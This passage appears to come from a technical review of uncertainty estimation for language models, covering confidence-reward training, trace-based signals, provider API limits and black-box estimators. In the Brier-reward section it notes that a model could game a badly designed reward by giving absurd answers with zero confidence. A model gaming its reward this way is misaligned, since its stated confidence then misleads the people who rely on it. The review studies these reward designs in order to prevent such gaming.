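Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured this on Qwen2.5-7B after RLVR, using the average probability of the tokens in the final answer as the model's confidence. On mathematics, the model was right 72.9 per cent of the time and its calibration error was 0.26, which is consistent with an average confidence of about 0.99. AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the calibration error was 0.36 but AUROC was 0.72. Small drops below full confidence still helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones there, possibly because the reasoning traces were short, at about 92 tokens.

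Sampling several complete traces recovers the missing factor, but longer reasoning requires more compute. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned this way. The alternative is to look for signs of doubt within a single trace. Ma and colleagues' results hint that such signs exist, since their token score covers the whole response and had an AUROC of 0.749 on mathematics after training.

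Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, treat the trace as a time series. At each token they compute three quantities:

- the entropy of the next-token distribution
- $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token
- the squared gradient of that probability with respect to the model's weights, as an estimate of how poorly the training data supports the choice

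They repeat all three for the eventual answer in place of the next token. Each of the six series then yields five numbers: its average early, midway and late in the trace, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A simple classifier learns from labelled examples to predict from these thirty numbers whether the answer is right. Its AUROC on school mathematics (GSM8K) and short logic puzzles (ProntoQA) was:

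| Model | GSM8K | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B (reasoning) | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (reasoning) | 0.727 | 0.657 |

Wrong traces generally showed more uncertainty throughout, and it fell less as the trace went on. In one example, the model had to say how much more likely one roll of a die was than two in a row. It correctly calculated the probabilities as 50 and 25 per cent, then considered their difference and their ratio. It chose the ratio and answered 200 per cent, but the expected answer was 25 per cent. The uncertainty signal rose to about 2.4 times its local average at the sentence where the model chose the ratio. But the largest peaks came at the opening of the trace and at the heading before the answer, so a peak alone doesn't show where an error is.

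The best AUROC from the first 300 tokens alone was 0.801, which suggests that a system could abandon a bad trace early. But many solutions to school problems aren't much longer than 300 tokens, so the saving may be small. For Qwen3 on GSM8K, a simpler score that averages how peaked the token distributions are did just as well, at 0.728. Grünefeld and colleagues also discarded traces that never reached an answer, about 10 per cent for the two reasoning models, which were probably among the hardest cases.

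The patterns don't carry over consistently between models either. In Llama 3.1, uncertainty followed a straight line more closely in correct traces, but in the reasoning models it did so in incorrect ones. A classifier fitted to one model might therefore give wrong results on another. The method is promising but has been tested on only five models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it still needs testing at scale. It also works only where the reasoning text and its probabilities are visible.

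### Rewarding an honest number

Another option is to change the reward so that it pays for a truthful confidence. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence $c$ after its answer and subtract the Brier score from the usual reward:

$$R = \text{correct} - (c - \text{correct})^2$$

"Correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q - \bigl[q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2\bigr]$$

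$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}[R]} = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

The second term is zero when $c = q$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the honest probability maximizes the reward. The reward is then $q^2$, which grows with $q$, so it is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence in it. Replacing the Brier score with the log loss creates a similar problem, because an honest answer with less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right then earns less than deliberate nonsense.

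The model still earns no reward for declining to answer. But if its confidence estimate is trustworthy, a user can apply the break-even rule afterwards, with a threshold that suits the stakes.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them. They also tested the models on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

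| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model's calibration error equals its share of wrong answers, and its AUROC is 0.50. Both results are consistent with a model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer. RLVR lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA because accuracy rose, but raised it on the other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed.

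The Brier reward cut the error on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Most of the drop in error came from the reward itself. Prompting the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model reached an error of 0.09 without this analysis, in answers of about 113 tokens.

HotpotQA was a favourable test because a model can learn to lower its confidence when a paragraph it needs is missing. On the other tasks the error was still 0.21. On mathematics, training with the Brier reward reduced the error to 0.10. A separate classifier matched that error and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, but it requires running a second large model. Damani and colleagues also found that, on unfamiliar tasks, the Brier-trained model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers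 to one question.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward of this kind works against itself. Their proof considers an overconfident model whose right answers carry more confidence than its wrong ones. Making right answers more frequent then raises average confidence, while better calibration seems to require lowering it. They express the conflict as the inner product of the two training directions:

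$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

Here $\ell$ is the calibration loss, $c$ is the average confidence, $R$ is the correctness of an answer, and $\phi$ is the confidence attached to that answer. Under their assumptions, the derivative and the covariance are both positive, so the product is negative and the two directions partly oppose each other.

But the derivation holds accuracy fixed when it works out the calibration direction, and the other direction raises accuracy. Suppose a model gives right answers a confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85, and 40 per cent of its answers are right. Average confidence is 0.89, which is 0.49 too high. If accuracy rises to 60 per cent, average confidence rises to 0.91, but the gap shrinks to 0.31. The proof shows that making confident answers rarer would lower accuracy, but not that raising accuracy makes calibration worse. In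 the paper's table, calibration error fell as accuracy rose.

There may still be a conflict in practice, and they propose avoiding it by separating the two goals. Their method, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer first and then a confidence. The reward for correctness adjusts only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration adjusts only the tokens of the confidence. On the same five sets of mathematics problems, the results were:

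| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Brier reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for separating the goals, since removing the separation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the calibration error. The case against the Brier reward is weaker. The model trained with it was 3.9 points less accurate than the GRPO model, but only 0.9 points less accurate than the GRPO model that also had to state a confidence. On two sets of programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the Brier reward's accuracy loss was larger, at 5.3 and 3.0 points, while DCPO stayed within a point of GRPO.

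DCPO's calibration reward has a theoretical flaw. The reward is the negative of the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines the answer's own correctness with the share of correct answers in the group of eight sampled for the same question. If the target were correctness alone, the model would maximise its expected reward by always stating an extreme confidence, as in the yes-or-no judgements that Xie and colleagues trained. Including the group share weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach leads to honest confidence, but the proof assumes a scoring rule that gives honest confidence the highest expected score, and the absolute gap doesn't do this. A version trained on correctness alone nevertheless had an error of only 0.138, perhaps because training stopped after about 120 steps, before confidence reached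 the extremes.

### Using the model's own confidence as the reward

All these methods need answers that someone can check. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, try to do without them. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten answers to a question, each starting from a different first token.
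2. For each answer, they average the gap between the probabilities of the top two candidates at every token of the final result.
3. They rank the ten answers by this gap and train a reward model to prefer those with the larger one.
4. They train the language model on that reward with PPO, or directly on the ranked pairs with DPO.

It seems odd that rewarding confidence should improve calibration, but with PPO it sometimes did:

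| Model and task | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5%, 61.1% | 0.251, 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1), GSM8K | 53.7%, 58.6% | 0.429, 0.419 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6%, 88.1% | 0.122, 0.125 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0%, 97.0% | 0.161, 0.051 |

The largest improvement was on the science questions of ARC Easy, where Gemma was right 97 per cent of the time. A model that accurate can be overconfident by at most 3 points on average, so an error of 0.161 means that Gemma was mostly underconfident. Training that raises confidence would fix that. Phi-2's gain seems to have come from higher accuracy. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose only from about 80 per cent before training to 81 per cent after.

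The DPO version raised the calibration error in both multiple-choice tests, from 0.251 to 0.309 for Phi-2 and from 0.161 to 0.188 for Gemma. Van Niekerk and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and they warn that the method may reinforce errors a model already makes with confidence. The Brier reward penalises such errors most heavily, but computing it requires the correct answers.

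## What providers do not reveal or let users control

Developers can retrain a model to state its confidence accurately, but most users reach a model through a provider's programming interface (API) and have to work with what it returns. Providers withhold training details, parts of the output and control over the settings, and each of these restrictions affects the uncertainty estimators differently.

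| What users lack | Examples | Effect on estimators |
|---|---|---|
| Training details | Preference data, reward model, strength of the KL penalty | All of them still run, but outsiders can't tell what the numbers should mean |
| Outputs | Log-probabilities, reasoning text, internal activations | Sequence log-probability, mean token entropy, P(True), the original semantic entropy, probes and trace methods can't run |
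| Control | Temperature, random seed, model version, serving system | Sampled agreement, discrete semantic entropy and verbalised confidence run only at the provider's settings, and an earlier calibration can expire |

An uncertainty estimator cannot run if the provider withholds the outputs it needs. It can still run when the provider does not disclose how the model was trained or takes away users' control, but users may keep trusting the number it produces after that number has come to mean little.

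### Training details

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training method in 2023, and newer developer guides still describe results rather than methods. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* presents GPT-6 Astra as the company's most aligned model yet but does not describe its alignment training. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that the model tends to think more per turn than Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting but does not explain why.

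Even partial disclosure would be useful. With the preference data alone, outsiders could count how often raters rejected hedged answers, as Zhou and colleagues did for an open reward model. With the reward model, they could repeat the hedging test by Fein and colleagues, though they would also need to know the strength of the KL penalty to work out how far the reward moved the probabilities. Without any of this, they have to infer the effects of training from the finished model's behaviour.

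### Log-probabilities and sampling settings in late 2026

OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 introduces GPT-6 Astra without support for log-probabilities or custom values of temperature and top-p. Developers have to remove these parameters unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", and neither Astra nor GPT-6.1 Sol offers that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they should still return log-probabilities when they answer without reasoning.

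As a partial workaround, a user could let Luna reason its way to an answer, then paste that answer into a second request with reasoning turned off to obtain P(True). But a model that can't reason may be bad at evaluating an answer that took a long calculation to reach.

Google has reversed its position on log-probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced them on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, as a way to see why Gemini chose one word over another. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer on Google's forum reported that log-probabilities had worked on two Gemini 3 models until one day the same request returned an error. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and was told that the system was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.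 A forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, but the error message supports it. The reply doesn't establish whether Gemini 4 returns log-probabilities.

Google stopped letting users control sampling settings in new Gemini models in July 2026. In its guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google tells developers that the model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and that later generations will return an error if developers set them. That rule applies to Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October. Gemini 3 models also no longer return several candidate answers per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Since Gemini 3.6 Flash, users can't write the opening of the model's reply, which rules out methods that force each sample to start with a different word.

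Anthropic made a similar change earlier. Anthropic states in its Claude Opus 5 migration guide that setting temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error, as it already did on Opus 4.7. Its list of changes in Opus 5.5 doesn't include restoring these settings.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only without reasoning | Only without reasoning |
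| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Ignored |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Should return an error |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | No | Error unless left at the default |

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, ignores these settings for Opus 4.7 without returning an error, so users may not realize that the settings have no effect. A researcher who compared Claude's answers at temperatures of 0.2 and 1 through OpenRouter would find that temperature made no difference, and could easily attribute this to the model rather than to the ignored setting.

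Losing the temperature setting may not matter much for routine use of sampled agreement. Google's default for Gemini 3 is 1.0, which is a sensible temperature for measuring uncertainty. The loss matters more for correcting the effects of post-training on calibration. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the calibration of an early RLHF model with a temperature of 2.5. To do the same, a user needs either log-probabilities to rescale or permission to sample at a higher temperature, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 offer neither.

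### Hidden reasoning

On Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning is always on, but the API omits the reasoning text unless the developer requests it. On Opus 5, requesting it returns readable summaries. The model may also decline requests to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply, and Anthropic labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". Gemini 3 returns what Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes as encrypted representations of the model's thought process, which developers can send back to continue a conversation but can't read.

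This rules out the time-series method of Grünefeld and colleagues, which needs the probability of every token in the trace. A summary can't replace these probabilities, because it omits the exact tokens the model chose and how close it came to choosing others. For reasoning models, losing the trace is probably worse than losing the answer's log-probability, which often carries little information once the trace has reached a conclusion.

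Anthropic bills for thinking tokens even when it doesn't return their text, so users can still estimate the length of the model's reasoning on a question. That length might be a rough sign of the question's difficulty, but users would first have to check it against labelled answers.

### What the restrictions cost on a computer-use test

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty estimators on models that had to choose where to click, given a screenshot and an instruction. A click was correct if it landed inside the target. They applied 27 estimators to four open-weight models on four datasets, then tried to apply them to three closed models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

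Only eight of the 27 estimators could run on the closed models. Thirteen of the others need logits, hidden states or attention, and the remaining six, including P(True) and the version of semantic entropy that weights groups by probability, need token probabilities. According to Kumar and colleagues, OpenAI had withdrawn log-probabilities for its reasoning models, Google had disabled them on Gemini 3 without notice, and Anthropic had never offered them.

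In all 16 pairings of an open model with a dataset, the estimator with the highest AUROC was one that can't run on the closed models. In 13 of them, it was a method that reads the network's hidden states. Part of these methods' advantage comes from training on labelled clicks, which the eight methods that can run on the closed models don't use.

The restriction reduces the best available AUROC more for some models than for others. On a set of desktop tasks called OSWorld-G, the best estimator for Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an AUROC of 0.786, and the best of the eight still usable under the restriction had 0.779. For POINTS-GUI-G-8B on the same tasks, the best estimator reached 0.820 and the best of the eight only 0.629.

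On the closed models, the best available AUROC ranged from 0.616 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld-G to 0.966 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a dataset of simpler screens. The best measure was stated confidence in six of the twelve comparisons and the share of sampled clicks that landed near the model's main click in the other six.

At least for the task Kumar and colleagues studied, a user has to choose an estimator for a closed model by testing on that model, because rankings from an open model are a poor guide. They ranked the eight surviving methods on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and on each closed model, using the same dataset. The rank correlation between the Qwen model and the closed models averaged 0.08 and ranged from −0.76 to 0.88. Between open models, the average for the same eight methods was 0.62. Rankings of eight methods are noisy, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the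 closed-model average, −0.22 to 0.37, is well below 0.62.

### When the model changes but the request does not

A calibration describes one model on one serving system. Providers replace both, sometimes in ways that a customer's program can't detect.

On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after the general release of Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google announced that requests for it would go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash now go to 3.6 Flash, which ignores temperature. A program written to draw ten answers from 3.5 Flash at temperature 0.5 therefore probably gets ten answers from a different model at a different temperature, with no error message.

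OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI released the name in May 2026 and had replaced the model behind it three times by early October. It is open about this and recommends other models for commercial products. But a model's behaviour can also change when its name is not meant to track the latest version. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how both handled images. It kept the same names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

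Users also can't tell whether a model name refers to a fixed version by checking it for a date, which companies used to include. Anthropic describes "claude-opus-5" as a fixed identifier although it has no date, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an undated name as the model's default snapshot.

A provider's change to a model can ruin a user's calibration even if the new version is just as accurate. Suppose a clinic's model is right 90 per cent of the time on half of its questions and 60 per cent of the time on the other half. The clinic draws enough samples for agreement to settle near those figures, and it accepts answers with agreement above 0.8. It therefore accepts only the easier half, with an error rate of 10 per cent. The provider then switches to an equally accurate version that has had more preference training, which raises agreement above 0.8 on every question, as in the worked case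 where a probability of 0.6 rose to 0.917. The clinic now accepts every answer, and its error rate rises to 25 per cent.

An ordinary accuracy test would miss this change, because the most common answer is right as often as before. The clinic could notice it without labelling any answers, since the share of answers it accepts has doubled. Labelling accepted answers as right or wrong gives firmer evidence. In a sample of 50, the chance of finding ten or more errors is about 2 per cent at the old error rate and 84 per cent at the new one.

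Bugs can mislead an estimator in the same way. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a fault in Anthropic's serving system that went undetected for weeks and stopped it from sampling the most likely tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, if the system couldn't pick the first token, agreement on the top answer would rise from 0.60 to 0.75, because the second token would take three quarters of the samples.

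### Testing whether a provider runs the stated model

The simplest check is to rerun a request on a trusted copy of the model and compare the text. This is unreliable because rounding can make two servers produce different text even when both run the model correctly. DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", tests whether the differences are small enough for rounding to explain.

It relies on a common way of sampling. The server adds random noise to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise depends only on the random seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce it. Karvonen and colleagues run the provider's finished text through the trusted copy in a single pass and, at each position, compare the provider's token $t$ with the token $v$ that the copy would have picked:

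$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's logit, $g$ its noise and $T$ the temperature. If the two tokens match, $\delta$ is zero.

Suppose the three tokens above get noise of 0.2, 1.0 and 0 at temperature 1. If the logits are the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, adding the noise gives totals of −0.31, −0.20 and −2.30, so the verifier expects the second token. If the provider returned the first, $\delta$ would be 0.11, which rounding might explain. If it returned the third, $\delta$ would be 2.10, which is far too large for rounding to explain. A single token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages over many tokens and compares the result with scores from servers it trusts.

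More than 98 per cent of tokens matched between honest systems. The test distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.999) within 300 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. This change was harder to detect in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, when the provider and the verifier might be using different GPUs, because honest runs differed more from each other.

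A second version compares compact fingerprints of the network's activations and needs only two tokens to detect the same compression. But the provider has to send the fingerprints, and they can't show whether the provider sampled the text properly.

Customers of companies that host open-weight models can already use the main test by sending requests at temperature zero, where the noise drops out of the formula, and replaying the answers on their own copy of the model. They can't test GPT-6 or Claude this way because they don't have the weights, but an auditor working inside the company could. Even then, a pass shows only that the provider is running the model it claims to run. If the provider openly switches to a new model, the test can still pass even though every customer's old calibration is wrong.

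### Why providers impose these limits

Google recommends leaving the temperature alone, warning that values below 1.0 can make Gemini 3 loop or perform worse on complex mathematics and reasoning. That justifies a warning, but it's a weak case for removing the setting, and it doesn't apply to a researcher who wants a higher temperature. Another reason given for limiting access is simplicity. When LossFunctionary asked in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* why Google's newer API had no field for log-probabilities, the reply was that Google had streamlined the API.

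Preventing copying is probably a stronger motive. Estimating a probability of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,400 samples, while a log-probability gives the value in a single request. That would be very useful to a rival training an imitation, and a full reasoning trace would also show the rival how the model reaches its answers. Anthropic's use of the word "extraction" for refused requests suggests this concern. Safety is another plausible motive, since a trace could contain dangerous details that the final reply leaves out.

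Providers could still give users better information about uncertainty. A provider could return P(True) as one number per answer, which would reveal little about the probabilities of other tokens. It could also publish a calibration plot with each release, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and tell users when a change to the model or the server makes the plot out of date.

### What open weights solve

Someone who runs an open-weight model can read its log-probabilities and activations, set the temperature and keep the same version for years. Batch-invariant kernels remove most of the numerical noise. If the developer has also released the base model, as with the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, users can measure how post-training changed the probabilities.

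A model's weights don't include the preference data or the reward model used to train it. Separating the effects of the training stages also requires intermediate versions of the model.

Many people also rent open-weight models from a host instead of running them themselves. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of hosts serving Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, in which some hosts' tool use was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version's. A hospital that calibrates its own copy and then moves to a cheaper host would need to repeat the calibration, or at least check the host with a test like DiFR.

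## Estimating uncertainty from outside

Someone who can only send requests and read replies can estimate uncertainty by repeating the question and comparing the answers, asking the model to state its confidence as a number, or having a second model judge the answer. With some labelled answers, they can also correct these scores, or replace a single answer with a set that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

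### How many samples are enough

If an answer has a probability $a$ of appearing in any one reply, its share of $n$ independent replies has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At $a = 0.7$, the standard error of the measured agreement is 14 percentage points with ten samples, 10 points with 20 and 4.6 points with 100. Suppose a clinic accepts answers with measured agreement above 0.8. It would accept an answer whose true agreement is 0.7 about 15 per cent of the time with ten samples, and about 1 per cent of the time with 100.

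Small samples also make a model look surer than it is. Sampled agreement measures the share of samples that give the most common answer, and which answer is most common depends partly on luck. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger group averages 62 per cent of ten samples and 54 per cent of 100. Small samples underestimate semantic entropy too. Five samples from the same even split give an average entropy of 0.58, while the true value is 0.69. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found this underestimate in practice and proposed a correction that estimates how many distinct meanings the model could produce, including those not yet sampled.

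More samples fix both problems, but they can't close a gap between agreement and accuracy. If answers with true share $a$ are right in a fraction $c$ of cases, the expected squared error of the measured share $\hat{a}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat{a} - c)^2\bigr] = (a-c)^2 + \frac{a(1-a)}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks with $n$. In the worked example where preference training raised a probability from 0.6 to 0.917, the typical error is 0.33 with ten samples and 0.32 with 100. The 90 extra requests barely reduce the error because every sample comes from the same distorted distribution.

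*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that semantic entropy for Llama 3.1 8B on 700 hard questions had an AUROC of 0.476 with 10 samples, 0.486 with 20 and 0.477 with 40. This was partly because the model often followed the same wrong line of reasoning in every sample. The grouping step also contributed, because it used a model trained on pairs of short sentences, which works poorly on several paragraphs of reasoning. On trivia questions, the same procedure reached an AUROC of 0.740.

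Adding a second kind of evidence seems to help more than drawing more samples of the first. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. Combining stated confidence with agreement over two samples raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average. The combination beat either signal alone, even when the single signal used many more samples, and adding samples to the combination brought diminishing returns. The gains were largest in mathematics.

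### Twenty-four methods on the same questions

The broadest comparison of methods that need only text is *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, June 2026), which tested 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Methods that rely on sampling used five replies at temperature 1. Each test used 500 questions, from three sets with free-text answers (trivia, multi-step questions and questions about a conversation) and one multiple-choice set, TruthfulQA. The table gives averages over the free-text sets for eight of the methods.

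| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |
| Stated distribution, five replies | 0.825 | 0.086 |
| Two guesses with probabilities, five replies | 0.820 | 0.119 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| Stated distribution, one reply | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| Stated confidence, one reply | 0.722 | 0.235 |

With 500 questions per test, each of these averages has a standard error of roughly 0.007. Sampling error could therefore explain the order of the top four, but not their lead over semantic entropy.

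To get a stated distribution, the user asks the model for several candidate answers plus "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. The model might give Canberra 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and none of the above 0.1. Because the total is fixed, the model can raise one probability only by lowering another. Even with a single reply, this method ranked answers slightly better than semantic entropy did with five replies.

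DiNCo makes a similar correction afterwards. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to Canberra and, when asked separately, 0.6 to Sydney, the two can't both be right, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by their sum, 1.5, to get 0.6. It then averages the result with sampled agreement. The division addresses a fault that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured, in which a model's confidences in four mutually exclusive options added up to far more than 100 per cent. Their remedy, presenting the answer as someone else's, takes less computation, but Wang and Zhang didn't include it.

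SteerConf repeats the question under prompts that range from very cautious to very confident, and multiplies three numbers:

$$C = \mu \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu} \cdot \kappa$$

Here $\mu$ is the average stated confidence, $\sigma$ its standard deviation across prompts, and $\kappa$ the share of replies that give the most common answer. If five prompts produce confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and four of the five answers agree, the score is $0.78 \times 0.87 \times 0.8 = 0.54$. Multiplying numbers below 1 can push the score too low. On the conversation questions, GPT-5-mini was right 96 per cent of the time, yet SteerConf's calibration error was 0.44. Wang and Zhang suspect that GPT-5-mini overreacts to the most cautious prompt.

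The two best methods on multiple-choice questions were designed for a known list of options. T3, which has the model argue for each option in turn before dividing its confidence among them, had an AUROC of 0.858. UF, which combines the entropy of the sampled answers with a test of how firmly the model sticks to an option, reached 0.856. Semantic entropy reached only 0.692.

No method was best in every case. For GPT-5-mini, the two-guess prompt ranked free-text answers best, while plain stated confidence from a single reply was the best calibrated. It therefore makes sense to test two or three methods that need little compute on the model in question. Much the same advice applies to computer-use agents, where rankings from open models were a poor guide to closed ones. A stated distribution is a sensible first choice because it needs no sampling settings and directly produces a usable number.

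### A separate model that judges the answer

An outsider can also train another model to predict whether an answer is right, as Hayes and colleagues did with Pinocchio. They collected 32,419 answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5, on 20 benchmarks, and labelled each one right or wrong. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the label from the question and the answer. Scoring an answer takes about a tenth of a second on one GPU, and a version a tenth of the size performs about as well.

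Its AUROC was 0.862 on new questions answered by the same seven models. It averaged 0.814 on thirteen models not used in training, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which was released after the training. By comparison, the stated confidence of three of the training models had an AUROC of 0.610 on the paper's main test set. Transfer to new models depended on training with weak models as well as strong ones. A version trained only on the four strongest averaged 0.649 on eleven models outside its training set.

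It isn't obvious what this number measures, because the predictor might simply recognise hard questions rather than assess particular answers. Accuracy ranges from 17 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam to 88 per cent on MMMU, and Pinocchio's prompt includes the benchmark's name. Based on the published size and accuracy of each benchmark, a score that gave every answer its benchmark's average accuracy would have an AUROC of about 0.75. That is higher than any of the baselines in the paper's main comparison, none of which used the name.

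An AUROC of 0.862 is too optimistic an estimate for a hospital or a law firm, whose questions don't come from a benchmark. AUROC on the main test set fell from 0.863 to 0.813 without the names of the benchmark and the model. Within single benchmarks it averaged 0.793 but varied widely, with 0.958 on LiveBench, 0.653 on graduate-level science questions, and 0.557 on the illustrated part of Humanity's Last Exam.

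Question difficulty explains only part of Pinocchio's performance. Hayes and colleagues took the 397 questions that at least one training model answered correctly and at least one answered incorrectly. Difficulty is the same for every answer to a given question, so a predictor that ignored the answers would score 0.5, whereas Pinocchio scored 0.726. When they blanked out the question and left the answer, AUROC on the main test set was still 0.805, although the benchmark's name stayed in the prompt. They also swapped answers between models while keeping the original model's name, and the scores followed the answer.

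Pinocchio therefore produces what the first section called a confidence score for one answer. It doesn't measure the target model's uncertainty, because it has no information about how often the model would have said something else. Using an outside judge can help catch errors, since it may rate a falsehood as implausible even if the target model repeats it in every sample. On the 700 hard questions where semantic entropy was no better than chance, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.811. Tone had little influence, as adding or removing phrases such as "I think" changed AUROC by less than 0.02.

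An outside judge also has limitations. Of 1,953 test answers, Pinocchio gave 48 wrong ones more than a 90 per cent chance of being right, and many of these fluently described something the image didn't show. Pinocchio reads only the first 800 characters of an answer. Its probabilities also transfer less well than its rankings, and its calibration error on four unseen open models was between 0.21 and 0.30.

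### Correcting scores with labelled answers

Repairing that kind of miscalibration takes fairly little labelled data. With 100 labelled answers per model, Hayes and colleagues reduced the error on those four models to between 0.05 and 0.08 using two standard methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never decreases. Both work on any score, including stated confidence and sampled agreement. Neither can reverse the order of two answers, so they leave discrimination essentially unchanged.

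Temperature scaling is the usual calibration method when the probabilities are available. It applies a single temperature $\tau$ to the candidate answers, chosen to minimize log loss on labelled questions.

If post-training had simply lowered the temperature, one $\tau$ would undo it. In the idealised case with two answers, a reward equal to the chance of being right and $\beta = 0.1$, it doesn't quite. Temperature scaling divides all log-odds by the same factor, but training multiplied them by different ones:

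| Original probability | After training | Log-odds multiplied by | After scaling with $\tau = 5.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.917 | 5.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.992 | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.9994 | 5.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.99996 | 4.6 | 0.85 |

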